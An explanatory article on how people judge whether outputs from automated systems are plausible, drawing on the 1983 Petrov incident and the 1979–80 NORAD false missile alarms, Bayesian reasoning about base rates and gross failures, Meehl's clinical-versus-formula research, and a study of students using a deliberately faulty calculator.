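# Plausibility checks people use to reject outputs from automated systems

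## What a plausibility check is, and three false missile warnings

A plausibility check is a judgement about whether an output fits what a person already knows, made without redoing the work that produced it. A clerk who sees a customer's age entered as 200 knows the record is wrong before finding the cause of the error. Pilots, nurses, social workers and forecasters judge their instruments, alarms, risk scores and models in the same way, and mathematicians and scientists now do so with results from artificial intelligence (AI). People sometimes reject an output on these grounds even when the system reports full confidence in it. In the best-known example, a Soviet officer decided in 1983 that a warning of nuclear attack was false.

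### The Petrov incident

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's Oko early-warning satellites. The satellites watched American missile fields for the infrared light of rocket exhaust, and a computer classified the signals. It registered one launch from the United States, then four more. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) reports that the computer rated the first detection as highly reliable, a panel lit up with the word "launch", and a new warning of "missile attack" followed as the count rose. Petrov judged the alarm false, and no missiles arrived.

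The likely cause was sunlight. According to Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), the satellite on watch was near the top of its orbit, almost 32,000 kilometres up, and a straight line from it through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American field for intercontinental missiles, continued to the sun. Soviet designers had chosen this grazing view so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. Near the autumn equinox, however, high clouds over Montana could reflect sunlight directly into the infrared sensors, and the missile count would rise as one cloud after another began to reflect. Their paper, *False alarm, nuclear danger*, presents the cloud explanation as a guess. It agrees with the little that is public about the official inquiry, which reportedly found that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and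 nuclear weapons incidents*).

Popular accounts give three reasons for Petrov's decision: a real attack would have been far larger, the satellite system was not trustworthy, and ground radar showed nothing. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) includes all three. These reasons differ a good deal in kind and strength.

Petrov later said that the size of the attack was his main reason for judging the warning false. A country that starts a nuclear war has to cripple the other side before the other side can fire back, and five missiles cannot do that. His training had taught him to expect hundreds. "When people start a war they don't start it with only five missiles," he told *The Washington Post* in 1999 (quoted in Sweeney, 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*). This is an example of a structural prior, which is knowledge of how a thing must be built or behave, and Petrov could apply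 it without knowing anything about satellites or clouds.

Distrust of the system differs from a plausibility check because it concerns the source of the warning, not its content. The armed forces had formally accepted the satellites for service only in December 1982, and operators knew that false alarms happened. These would have been equally strong reasons to doubt a warning of five hundred missiles.

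The lack of radar detections was weak evidence when Petrov had to decide. Ground radar could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon, perhaps 15 minutes before they arrived. The satellites were meant to extend that warning to about 30 minutes. For roughly the first 15 minutes, then, the radars would have shown nothing even if the attack had been real. The lack of detections became informative only later, and Sweeney reports that Petrov did not relax until about 23 minutes had passed and the missiles should have landed.

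Podvig's account, which draws on the journalist David Hoffman's interview with Petrov, adds two considerations. Petrov thought a surprise attack was unlikely, even in that tense autumn. The crew could look at the picture from the satellite's sensors as well as the computer's assessment of it, and the picture did not confirm a launch. The picture gave them new evidence about this particular alarm, although it came from the same satellite and so could share some of its faults.

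Accounts disagree about what Petrov told his superiors. Sweeney wrote that he decided not to notify them of a report he believed was false. Forden and colleagues wrote that he took no action, and that the General Staff seems to have been telephoning him for information. Korducki and Podvig, one of Forden's two co-authors in 2000, both wrote that he called the higher command to report a false alarm. This last version fits best with how the system worked. The computer's alarm went up the chain of command automatically, so staying silent would not have stopped it, and it was more useful to report that the alarm was false.

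Podvig also thinks that Petrov's decision did not prevent a war by itself. Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before ordering a launch. In response to the alarm, the General Staff could at most have issued a preliminary command, which opens the channels for a launch order without giving one. Podvig thinks that officers higher up would probably have recognised the alarm as false anyway. Petrov's decision was an override, a human decision that departs from a system's output, and it came at one of several points where somebody could have overridden the alarm. His superiors first praised him, then interrogated him repeatedly, and finally reprimanded him for errors in the logbook.

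### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

The United States had comparable alarms a few years earlier, which are documented in declassified records. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command, used computers in Colorado to combine satellite and radar data. It sent the results to the Pentagon's command centre and to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers. Both also received data directly from some of the sensors, which proved very important during the alarms.

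On 9 November 1979 the displays showed a full-scale Soviet attack. Wright's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015) describes the unmistakable signature of a strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) indicate that software simulating a Soviet attack, in use for testing NORAD's computers, had passed into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later conceded that the exact failure could not be reproduced. Newspapers had reported instead that someone loaded a training tape by mistake.

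Petrov's reasoning would have made this false alarm look real, since the attack on the screen was as large as a first strike ought to be. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, told President Jimmy Carter that NORAD's staff could not immediately identify the display as false. His memorandum went to the White House file with Odom's covering note, *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Brown explained that the direct data exposed the error. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed anomalies that a real attack could not have produced. The early-warning satellites and radars were working normally. The satellites showed no launches, and the radars showed no submarine-launched missiles, although NORAD's display had more than 200 of them on the way.

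According to Brown, it took less than six minutes to reach a firm verdict, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight. NORAD officers later told Senator Gary Hart that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false alarm almost from the outset, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's account. In the meantime, ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him aboard. Robert Gates, a National Security Council staff member who later ran the CIA, recalled that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute away from telephoning Carter when he learned that the other warning systems showed nothing.

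This case was settled by corroboration, which means checking a second source of evidence whose errors do not share a cause with the first. A stray test program could make NORAD's display show missiles, but it could not change the data that came directly from the sensors. Luck also helped. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, pointed out that the outcome could have been more dangerous if the alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests, because satellites would then have shown real launches. Such a coincidence was plausible, since the Soviet Union made 50 to 60 test launches a year, according to Brown's *False Missile Alerts* (1980).

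In June 1980 the displays were much less convincing. NORAD tested its lines to the other centres by continuously sending them a message in the format it would use for an attack, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip in the equipment that prepared the messages began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. The first sign came on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles and the display at the Pentagon's alternate centre showed 9,000. Both cleared within seconds, and nobody raised an alert. Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) uses the declassified papers to reconstruct the longer episode of 3 June as follows.

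| Time (Eastern) | Command centre | What the display showed |
|---|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC | 2 submarine-launched missiles; 18 seconds later, 200 |
| 02:31 | SAC | 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 02:37 | Pentagon | 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| After 02:39 | Probably the Pentagon | 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had already landed |

Senators Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated for the Senate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), lists three reasons Air Force staff gave for rejecting the data: the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow any sequence expected of an attack, and different command posts were receiving different figures. The first is a failure of corroboration and the other two are failures of plausibility, the last because the screens were all supposed to carry the same message.

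The senators did not rank these reasons, but Brown in effect did. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), he told Carter that duty officers had been aware "from the beginning" that the alarm was probably false because there was no sensor signal. The fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated after Carter had read it also gives the most weight to the missing signal. The officers again relied mainly on the lack of corroboration, and implausibility was a supporting reason. Of the three warnings, only the one in 1983 was judged mainly by what an attack should look like.

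Staff continued to follow alert procedures even though they doubted the warning. About two minutes after the first false reading, SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. At 02:49, when every command post was already convinced that the data were wrong, the Pentagon's duty officer called a Threat Assessment Conference, one step below the conference that brings in the president. In response, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. The alert lasted 33 minutes. Hart and Goldwater explained the conference as a way to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation far too generous. In his reading, the staff gave great weight to a display of random numbers, despite having contrary data in front of them, because their checklists did not cover what to do when they distrusted a machine.

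Three days later, the error came back while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to try to reproduce the fault. SAC started its engines again and took 17 minutes to stand down. A person can privately and correctly reject an output while the organisation still acts as though it might be true.

The remedies relied on corroboration. SAC's duty officer had been instructed to alert the bombers at any indication of attack. According to *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper from July 1980, SAC would now wait for either NORAD's statement of confidence or data directly from the sensors. NORAD also removed the field for the number of missiles from its test message. None of these changes required officers to judge whether an attack made sense.

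### Plausibility, verification and corroboration

Verification means redoing the work behind an output or proving it correct. The crew at Serpukhov-15 tried something similar when they checked their equipment and software. They found no malfunction because nothing had broken. The alarm was false because the program could not properly interpret a pattern of light. NORAD's verification took far longer. Engineers reran the system for days, and in July Brown told a surprised Carter that the suspected chip had not failed again in tests.

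A plausibility check takes seconds and needs no access to the machine, but it can show only that something is probably wrong, not what. Its quality depends entirely on the person's knowledge. The check compares the output with what the person already knew, whereas corroboration adds new evidence about the case at hand. Officers in all three incidents combined the methods.

The checks themselves fall into five kinds.

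| Kind of check | What the person asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Possible range | Can the value occur at all? | Nobody is 200 years old. |
| Order of magnitude | Is the value far too large or too small for this sort of thing? | An electricity bill for a small flat is a thousand times last month's. |
| Base rate | How often does this happen in cases like this one? | Thousands of missile detections have come in, and none was an attack. |
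| Internal consistency | Do the parts of the output agree with each other? | Two screens that carry the same message show 2,020 and 9,000 missiles. |
| Fit with motive or mechanism | Would anyone do this, or could anything cause it? | A first strike arrives while the attacker's leader is visiting the target. |

The last example happened on 5 October 1960. A radar in Greenland signalled a large Soviet attack on the United States while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York visiting the United Nations. The radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon.

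Some of these kinds of check give stronger evidence of error than others. A value outside the possible range, or a flat contradiction between two parts of an output, is close to proof of error. So was the report of 220 missiles that had "already landed" on a country where nothing had exploded. That report is a good example of a gross failure, a malfunction that makes an output wildly wrong. Base rates and motives are weaker evidence because they can only make an output unlikely, and it may still be correct.

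These kinds of check can also be combined. Petrov judged the order of magnitude, but the number of missiles he expected depended on his view of the Americans' motive. Five were too few for the purpose of a first strike. If the Americans had wanted something else, such as a demonstration or the destruction of a single headquarters, five might have been plenty.

A base rate is the frequency of an event in the relevant class of cases, regardless of the evidence in any particular case. Hart and Goldwater's figures give one for missile warnings. Between January 1979 and June 1980, American command centres held 3,703 routine conferences to evaluate signals or changes to the sensors, and another 147 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. None of them concerned an attack. An officer who knew this had good reason to expect the next alarm to be false too, but the count alone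 is not enough to work out how far that expectation should outweigh a given warning.

### Two ways to be wrong

Someone who checks an output for plausibility can reject one that is right (a false rejection) or accept one that is wrong (a missed error). In missile warning, a false rejection means ignoring a real attack, and a missed error means reacting to an attack that does not exist.

Guarding against either error, accepting a false warning or dismissing a real one, tends to make the other more likely. Brown recognised this in June 1980, when he promised Carter that the experience of repeated false alarms would not cause "a real alarm to be ignored". An enemy who knew that officers discount implausible data could also introduce such data before attacking. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers, who had been good at recognising erroneous data, could have dealt with a real attack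 that began this way.

This helps explain why SAC started its bombers' engines at the first doubtful sign. The step could be reversed, and it kept the bombers from being caught on the ground if the warning was real. Hart and Goldwater called it prudent, but it also carried risk. When reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see an American alert on their own warning systems and respond in kind, a defence official would not rule it out.

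### The limits of incident reports

Incidents like these show that plausibility checks can work and how people reason when they make them, but not how often the checks work, because nobody recorded the incidents for that purpose. NORAD's spokesmen thought that its equipment sent out a false message two or three times a year, but the command kept no record of such events before June 1980. Soviet evidence is even weaker. Podvig describes the documentary evidence as virtually nonexistent, which leaves memoirs, semi-official histories and interviews. Petrov's own explanations date from 16 to 30 years after the incident, when he knew how it had ended.

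Correct dismissals of false warnings are also more likely to be reported than mistaken dismissals of correct readings, because people who make that mistake have every reason to keep quiet. A less famous Soviet episode is more useful in one respect, because the total number of cases is roughly known. In the mid-1970s, according to Podvig, a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Staff at all but one recognised the order as a mistake, and the remaining centre put its unit on alert. The record does not include how staff at the other centres knew.

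Even a complete list of missile warnings would contain no information about false rejections, the main danger in a rule like Petrov's, because no real attack ever came. Every rejection was therefore correct, and an officer who dismissed all alarms without looking at them would have had the same perfect record as Petrov.

That rule would have dismissed a real small strike, such as an accidental launch, an unauthorised one, or a few missiles aimed at the Soviet leadership. The designers of the Soviet warning system evidently thought such events possible, since it had separate categories for a single target, a group of targets and a massive launch. American officers did not find a small number reassuring either. On 3 October 1979, one of three West Coast radars reported "with high confidence" a single submarine-launched missile that would come down 150 nautical miles off Oregon, according to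 Odom's *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979). William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, joined the emergency call at four in the morning. He found it "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit, and nobody on the call could have worked that out from the number of missiles.

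## When prior knowledge should outweigh a system's output

How far a person should trust prior knowledge over a machine depends on how likely the event was beforehand, and on how much more often the system would produce this output if the event were real than if it were not. Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the 18th-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, combines the two. In its odds form the rule is

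posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The prior odds express a person's belief before seeing the output, and the posterior odds express what that belief should be afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the output if the event is real, divided by the probability of that output if it is not.

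### A warning of five missiles

The rule applies to a warning like the one Petrov received. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that the chance of an American attack on an ordinary night is 1 in 100,000, that the satellites would detect a real attack 99% of the time, and that they raise a false alarm on one night in 100. A warning is then 99 times as likely on a night with an attack as on a night without one. It raises the chance of an attack from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000, so the warning is still almost certainly false.

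The size of the reported attack is further evidence. Suppose 1% of real attacks and 50% of false alarms would appear on the screen as five missiles or fewer. The likelihood ratio is then 0.01 divided by 0.5, or 1/50, and the odds of a real attack fall to about 1 to 50,000. This calculation expresses Petrov's structural prior in numbers. A warning of several hundred missiles would raise the odds instead. If 90% of real attacks and only 1% of false alarms look like that, the likelihood ratio is 90.

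| Evidence | Odds of a real attack on an ordinary night (prior 1 in 100,000) | Odds of a real attack in a crisis (prior 1 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Any warning | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 10 |
| Five missiles or fewer | 1 to 50,000 | 1 to 500 |
| Several hundred missiles | 1 to 11 | 9 to 1 |

The same screen can therefore justify opposite conclusions in different months. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that only one attack in 100 would be small. An officer who thought one in five might be small, perhaps because he took the risk of accidental launches seriously, would get odds of about 1 to 25 in a crisis instead of 1 to 500.

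A missile-warning system's high confidence rating is evidence of a launch only if real launches receive high ratings more often than false alarms do. If sunlight on clouds is rated "highly reliable" as often as a rocket is, the rating has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the duty officer should ignore it.

Real officers do not have such precise numbers. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a paper listed by Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, warns that the probabilities may be "fuzzy" because there is so little evidence for estimating them. For example, the 147 American conferences on possibly threatening detections were all false alarms, but by the usual statistical standard of 95% confidence, this shows only that fewer than about one such detection in 50 is real. Anyone who puts the chance at one in 100,000 must be relying on other knowledge, such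 as a view of what the other government wants.

### Alarms for rare events

Base rates matter just as much for everyday alarms. For example, a hospital might have an alarm for a dangerous infection that 1% of patients have. The alarm goes off for 90% of infected patients and 5% of the others. Among 10,000 patients, 100 have the infection, and the alarm goes off for 90 of them. It also goes off for 495 of the 9,900 uninfected patients, so only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are correct.

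The prior odds of infection are 1 to 99, and the likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 5%, or 18. The posterior odds are therefore 18 to 99, or 1 to 5.5, which means about 15% of alarms are correct. The alarm is good evidence, but very few patients are infected to begin with. Better detection would hardly help, because an alarm that caught every infection would still be right only 17% of the time. Cutting false alarms from 5% of uninfected patients to 1% would raise the share of correct alarms to 48%.

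A nurse who assumed that every alarm was false would be right 85% of the time, but she would miss 90 infected patients. She can use the base rate to judge how much to doubt alarms in general, but not to pick out the real ones, which requires information that differs between patients.

### Why large gaps deserve suspicion

Many systems produce a number instead of an alarm, and a person can compare it with her own estimate. Suppose a website publishes readings from a town's thermometer, and a resident guesses the temperature before looking. The thermometer works 99% of the time, and its errors then have a standard deviation of 1 degree, so about two thirds of these readings are within 1 degree of the truth. The other 1% of the time it fails badly, and its errors have a standard deviation of 10 degrees. The errors in the resident's guesses have a standard deviation of 3 degrees and are independent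 of the thermometer's. All the errors are normally distributed.

The gap between the reading and the guess is the difference between two independent errors, so their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up. When the thermometer works, the variance of the gap is 1 + 9 = 10, which gives a standard deviation of 3.16 degrees. When it has failed, the variance is 100 + 9 = 109 and the standard deviation is 10.44 degrees. The height of a normal curve with standard deviation s is proportional to (1/s) × exp(−gap²/2s²). Dividing the height of the failure curve by the height of the working curve gives the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule becomes

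odds of gross failure = (1/99) × (3.16/10.44) × exp(0.0454 × gap²)

Because the gap is squared inside an exponential, the odds of gross failure rise very slowly at first and then very fast. A gap of 15 degrees is five times as large as a gap of 3, but the odds are about 18,000 times as high. The table gives the probabilities for this case and two variations.

| Gap in degrees | 1% failures, resident's error 3 | 0.1% failures, resident's error 3 | 1% failures, resident's error 9 |
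|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 22% | 3% | 0.9% |
| 12 | 68% | 17% | 1.1% |
| 15 | 99% | 89% | 1.4% |
| Gap at which failure becomes more likely than not | 11.3 | 13.4 | 38.7 |

A gap of 3 degrees lowers the probability of a failure from 1% to 0.5%, because the resident's estimate is often off by 3 degrees and a broken thermometer would usually have shown a stranger reading.

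She can also use the calculation to estimate the temperature. If the thermometer works, she should give its reading 90% of the weight, because it is much more precise than her guess. If it has failed, she should give her guess 92% of the weight. Averaging over the two possibilities, she should move her estimate 2.7 degrees towards a reading 3 degrees away, but only 1.4 degrees towards one 15 degrees away.

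Weather centres use a version of this model to screen observations, with a computer forecast in place of the resident's guess. In slides from the Met Office, Britain's weather service, Andrew Lorenc assumes that a small fraction of observations are worthless and the rest have normally distributed errors. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an observation is correct, given its distance from the forecast. The Joint Center for Satellite Data Assimilation's *Generic QC Filters* describes software that does this calculation. As in the thermometer example, the software adds the variances of the forecast and the observation. It rejects an observation when the probability of gross error exceeds a chosen threshold.

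The model also works for laboratory instruments. *Automated Outlier-Robust Bayesian Profile Fitting for Magnetically Confined Plasmas* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies it to KSTAR, a South Korean fusion experiment. Kim and colleagues fitted a smooth temperature curve to readings from different places in the hot gas, and assumed that 0.3% of readings came from an error distribution 20 times as wide as the normal one. On these settings, a reading has probably failed once it is about 4.2 standard deviations from the curve. In one example, the method flagged three of 27 readings. A conventional fit that treated all 27 as reliable made the steep region at the edge of the gas more than twice as wide and overestimated the temperature at the centre. Kim and colleagues describe the 0.3% as a practical setting, not a measured failure rate, and a person doing a plausibility check usually has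 to guess this number too.

The second column of results in the table implies that if a system improves while the check stays the same, a larger share of the check's rejections will be wrong. If the resident rejects every reading more than 12 degrees from her guess and 1% of readings are failures, she correctly rejects about 250 of every 100,000 readings and wrongly rejects about 15. If the failure rate falls to 0.1%, she correctly rejects only 25 but still wrongly rejects about 15, so the share of her rejections that are wrong rises from about 6% to 37%. In both cases, her rule also misses about three quarters of gross failures, because they happen to land within 12 degrees of her guess.

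*On the use of a Huber norm for observation quality control*, a study of the system at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, found that assuming outliers are gross errors unrelated to the state of the atmosphere is a poor assumption for almost all modern observing systems. It recommends a distribution in which large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, so that an outlying observation keeps some influence on the forecast. The centre could then safely relax its check of observations against the previous forecast.

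The last column shows the problem with a vague prior. Someone who knows the month but not the town might guess the temperature with a standard deviation of 9 degrees. A gap of 15 degrees then leaves the probability of failure at only 1.4%, and failure doesn't become the better explanation until the gap reaches almost 39 degrees. A check this loose would catch a reading of 200 degrees but almost nothing else. In *Variational Quality Control*, a lecture on the European Centre's methods, Elias Holm calls a good description of the forecast's own errors essential for effective checking. A person likewise has to know how wrong her own expectation could be before she can interpret a disagreement.

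### The broken leg

In the thermometer example the resident is less accurate than a working instrument but can still recognise a broken one. A person may also know a fact about the case that the system does not. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, invented the standard example of this. As Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, retells it, a table of past behaviour shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this should put the chance that he goes close to zero. Meehl returned to the argument in a 1957 article entitled *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*

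A broken-leg cue is a rare, decisive fact that the person knows and the system does not. Bayes' rule shows how decisive it has to be. If the odds that Glotz goes to the cinema on a Friday start at 9 to 1, a cue makes him more likely to stay at home only if it is more than nine times as common on Fridays when he stays at home as on Fridays when he goes out. A broken leg easily meets this standard. A cold or a pile of unmarked essays probably does not, although either would seem a persuasive reason to expect him to stay at home.

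Meehl himself was wary of such stories. In 1989 he and two other psychologists, Robyn Dawes and David Faust, accepted that a clinician could beat a formula by spotting a rare fact. But they wrote that "when operating freely, clinicians apparently identify too many 'exceptions'" (quoted in CogSci Summaries), and concluded that people would be more accurate overall if they relied on the formula alone.

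A small number of false exceptions can cancel the benefit of the real ones. Suppose that an observer follows Glotz for 1,000 Fridays. The formula always predicts that he will go to the cinema and is wrong 100 times, ten of them because of a real broken leg. The observer notices all ten and corrects them. She also overrides the formula on 40 other Fridays for irrelevant reasons, and on those days Glotz goes 90% of the time, as usual. These 40 overrides gain her four correct predictions by luck and lose her 36. She makes 122 errors in total, against the formula's 100. With these numbers, she would beat the formula only if she made 12 or fewer false exceptions.

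Research comparing human and statistical prediction generally supports those who are sceptical of overriding a formula. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reviewed 136 studies of predictions about health and human behaviour. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the clinician was clearly more accurate in eight, and the two were about equal in the other 64. In most of the studies the clinicians had all of the formula's information and more, so they had a chance to notice unusual facts that the formula left out. In a 1943 study, for instance, counsellors predicted new college students' grades from interviews, personality tests and an eight-page personal record. An equation using only a test score and a school record predicted the men's grades better and the women's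 about equally well. The eight studies that favoured clinicians had no obvious features in common, and a clinician's experience made little or no difference.

Recht offers a mathematical reason for these results. Suppose a person and a formula have the same data about each case and are both scored on their average success. Cases with identical data must all receive the same prediction, and the prediction with the best average score depends only on how often the outcome occurs among those cases. A good formula estimates that frequency directly. A person who treats some of those cases differently can only do worse than the ideal rule. The argument does not apply to a real broken leg, because that fact is missing from the formula's data, but it does apply to evaluating the person. When a clinician said that a case was different, Meehl's answer was to count how often such claims had been right.

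These findings leave room for plausibility checks, since the studies mostly compared two ways of combining information when the formula was working as intended. This is like the 99% of cases in which the thermometer makes only ordinary errors, where the model also favours relying on the system. The studies are therefore a much better guide to the case of a social worker who thinks a risk score of 14 should be 11 than to that of a clerk who rejects an age of 200, which is a gross failure. Average accuracy can also obscure the value of catching rare disasters. A person who slightly worsens a thousand ordinary predictions but catches one catastrophic error will score badly and may still be worth having.

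### Whose expectations deserve weight

Much expert knowledge takes the form of intuition that the expert cannot explain. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, tried to establish when other people should trust it. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied the successes of firefighters and other professionals. They expected to disagree and mostly did not. They agreed on two conditions:

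- The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what the expert can observe and what happens next.
- The expert must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with rapid and clear feedback.

Nurses in newborn intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first they could not explain how, but when researchers questioned them about particular cases, they identified a range of cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. People who pick stocks or make long-term political forecasts do not meet the first condition, because the events are too unpredictable for anyone to acquire the skill. *Expertise in Decision Making*, by Larrick and Feiler, describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise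 emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who had intuitions about which of his patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by touching their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them himself, which made his predictions look excellent. A reviewer whose rejections nobody investigates has a milder version of this problem, because she never learns which rejected outputs were right.

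The conditions apply to individual tasks rather than whole professions. An auditor may be skilled at judging accounts receivable and poor at recognising signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Experts often do not notice when they have moved to a task they are less skilled at. Kahneman and Klein found that confidence is an unreliable sign of accuracy, partly because people feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is flimsy. They were more positive about the ability to recognise when a case fits no familiar pattern, which they count as one of the marks of real expertise. A plausibility check needs something close to that ability, though an unusual case does not prove that the system is wrong.

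In the thermometer model, overconfidence can lead the resident to reject many good readings. Suppose she believes the errors in her guesses have a standard deviation of 3 degrees when it is really 9. She rejects readings more than 11.3 degrees from her guess, which would be the right threshold if her belief were correct. She then wrongly rejects about one in five readings from a working thermometer, compared with about four in 10,000 if she were as accurate as she thinks.

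Petrov's expectation does not fit this scheme well. He could not have learned from practice what a nuclear attack looks like, because no attack of the kind he was watching for had ever happened. He reasoned from what a first strike has to accomplish. People also do not need years of feedback to know that nobody lives to 200. When a person can state the reason for rejecting an output, others can examine that reason directly, so Kahneman and Klein's conditions matter most when the person has only a feeling that something is wrong.

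### Shared errors and outdated knowledge

These calculations all assume that the person's errors are independent of the system's, but often they are not. If a hospital adds a second alarm that is as accurate as the first and makes independent errors, the chance that the patient is infected rises from 15% when one alarm goes off to 77% when both do. But if half of the first alarm's false alarms have a cause that always sets off the second one too, such as a contaminated blood sample, two alarms raise the chance to only 24%. If the second alarm merely repeats the first, the chance stays at 15%.

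Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became US Secretary of Defense, argued in 1987 that redundant missile-warning sensors were very unlikely to give false information at the same time unless they shared a way of failing, according to the notes on his work in *NC3 is there a ghost in the machine* (2018).

If a person sees the system's output before making her own estimate, her estimate is no longer independent, because a number that someone has just seen pulls her estimate towards it. Psychologists call this anchoring. Kahneman and Klein give the example of asking one group whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and another whether it costs more or less than $30,000, before both groups estimate the price. Their estimates can be expected to differ by about $35,000, half the difference between the anchors. If the resident's guess moves halfway towards a reading that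 is 12 degrees away, the gap shrinks to 6 degrees. Applying the formula to this smaller gap would give a probability of failure of 1.5% instead of 68%. The check works much better if she writes down her guess before she looks at the reading.

Prior knowledge can also go out of date. Recht points out that statistical rules lose accuracy as populations change, and that medical risk assessments may stay the same for decades although they become ineffective within years. People's expectations age in the same way, and usually nobody schedules an update. Suppose the town has become 6 degrees warmer than the resident remembers, but she still rejects readings more than 11.3 degrees from her guess. She will wrongly reject almost 5% of the readings from a working thermometer, compared with about four in 10,000 before. The readings she wrongly rejects are all warm ones, which would have shown her that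 the town had changed.

*Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (2021) replaces the normal distribution for prior knowledge in a statistical model with heavier-tailed distributions, which give more probability to values far from the expected one. This is meant to let the data prevail when they conflict with the prior, and to change the conclusions little when the two agree.

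For the resident, this would mean allowing for gross failures in her own guesses. The original model allowed them only in the thermometer, which made thermometer failure the likely explanation for every large gap. If 1% of her guesses are also gross failures, with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, the probability that the thermometer has failed at a gap of 15 degrees drops from 99% to about 51%. If 5% of her guesses are, it drops to about 18%. A very large gap shows that either the person or the system is probably badly wrong, and to judge which, the person has to consider how often she makes errors that large.

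### Unequal costs

The decision to reject an output should depend on the consequences of a mistake as well as its probability, because rejecting a correct output and accepting a wrong one rarely cause equal losses. Recht gives the general rule from decision theory, which is to choose the action with the lowest average loss, given the probability of each outcome. Under this rule, people should reject an output when the odds that it is wrong exceed the loss from a false rejection divided by the loss from a missed error.

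The odds that a hospital's infection alarm is false are 5.5 to 1. If overlooking an infection is 20 times as bad as giving a healthy patient an unnecessary test, the nurse should reject an alarm only when the odds that it is false exceed 20 to 1. She should therefore order the test, even though she correctly believes that the patient is probably healthy. Counting how often she acted on false alarms would not show whether she made good decisions.

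In the thermometer example, the relative harm of accepting a bad reading and rejecting a good one has only a modest effect on the threshold. If both mistakes are equally bad, the resident should reject readings more than 11.3 degrees from her guess. If accepting a bad reading is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 8.8 degrees, and if rejecting a good one is ten times as bad, it rises to 13.3. The probability that a reading is wrong rises so steeply with its distance from her guess that most readings should clearly be accepted or rejected, whichever mistake is worse. Alarms that can only be on or off have no such steep rise, so the relative harm of the two mistakes matters much more.

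People also rarely have to choose between fully accepting an output and fully rejecting it. In the crisis version of the missile example, a warning of five missiles leaves the odds of an attack at 1 to 500, or 1 to 25 for an officer who takes small strikes more seriously. At either figure, a reversible precaution may be reasonable, such as starting the bombers' engines, as SAC did in 1980. Launching missiles in reply would still be unreasonable, because the warning is almost certainly false and a mistaken launch would start a war. The officer does not need to know which figure is right to order the precaution, and someone can check the radar while the bombers wait.

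## Controlled experiments on catching wrong outputs

In an experiment, researchers know which outputs are wrong, often because they introduced the errors themselves. They can therefore count how many errors people miss and how many correct outputs people reject. Recent experiments have tested students, teachers, programmers and doctors in this way, and in most of them people missed about half of the errors or more.

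### A calculator with wrong answers

In three studies, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019, *When calculators lie*) gave a total of 482 American undergraduates maths problems and an onscreen calculator. The researchers programmed the calculator to show 362 of the students wrong answers to certain problems. The other 120, all in the first study, had a working calculator for comparison.

One problem was to find the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942, which is 52. Another was to find the price per credit hour when a student paid $6,766 for 12 credit hours, which is $563.83. In the first study, the calculator added 15% to both answers and rounded them, so the students saw 60 and 648. In the other two studies, it added 120%, which gave 114 and about 1,240.

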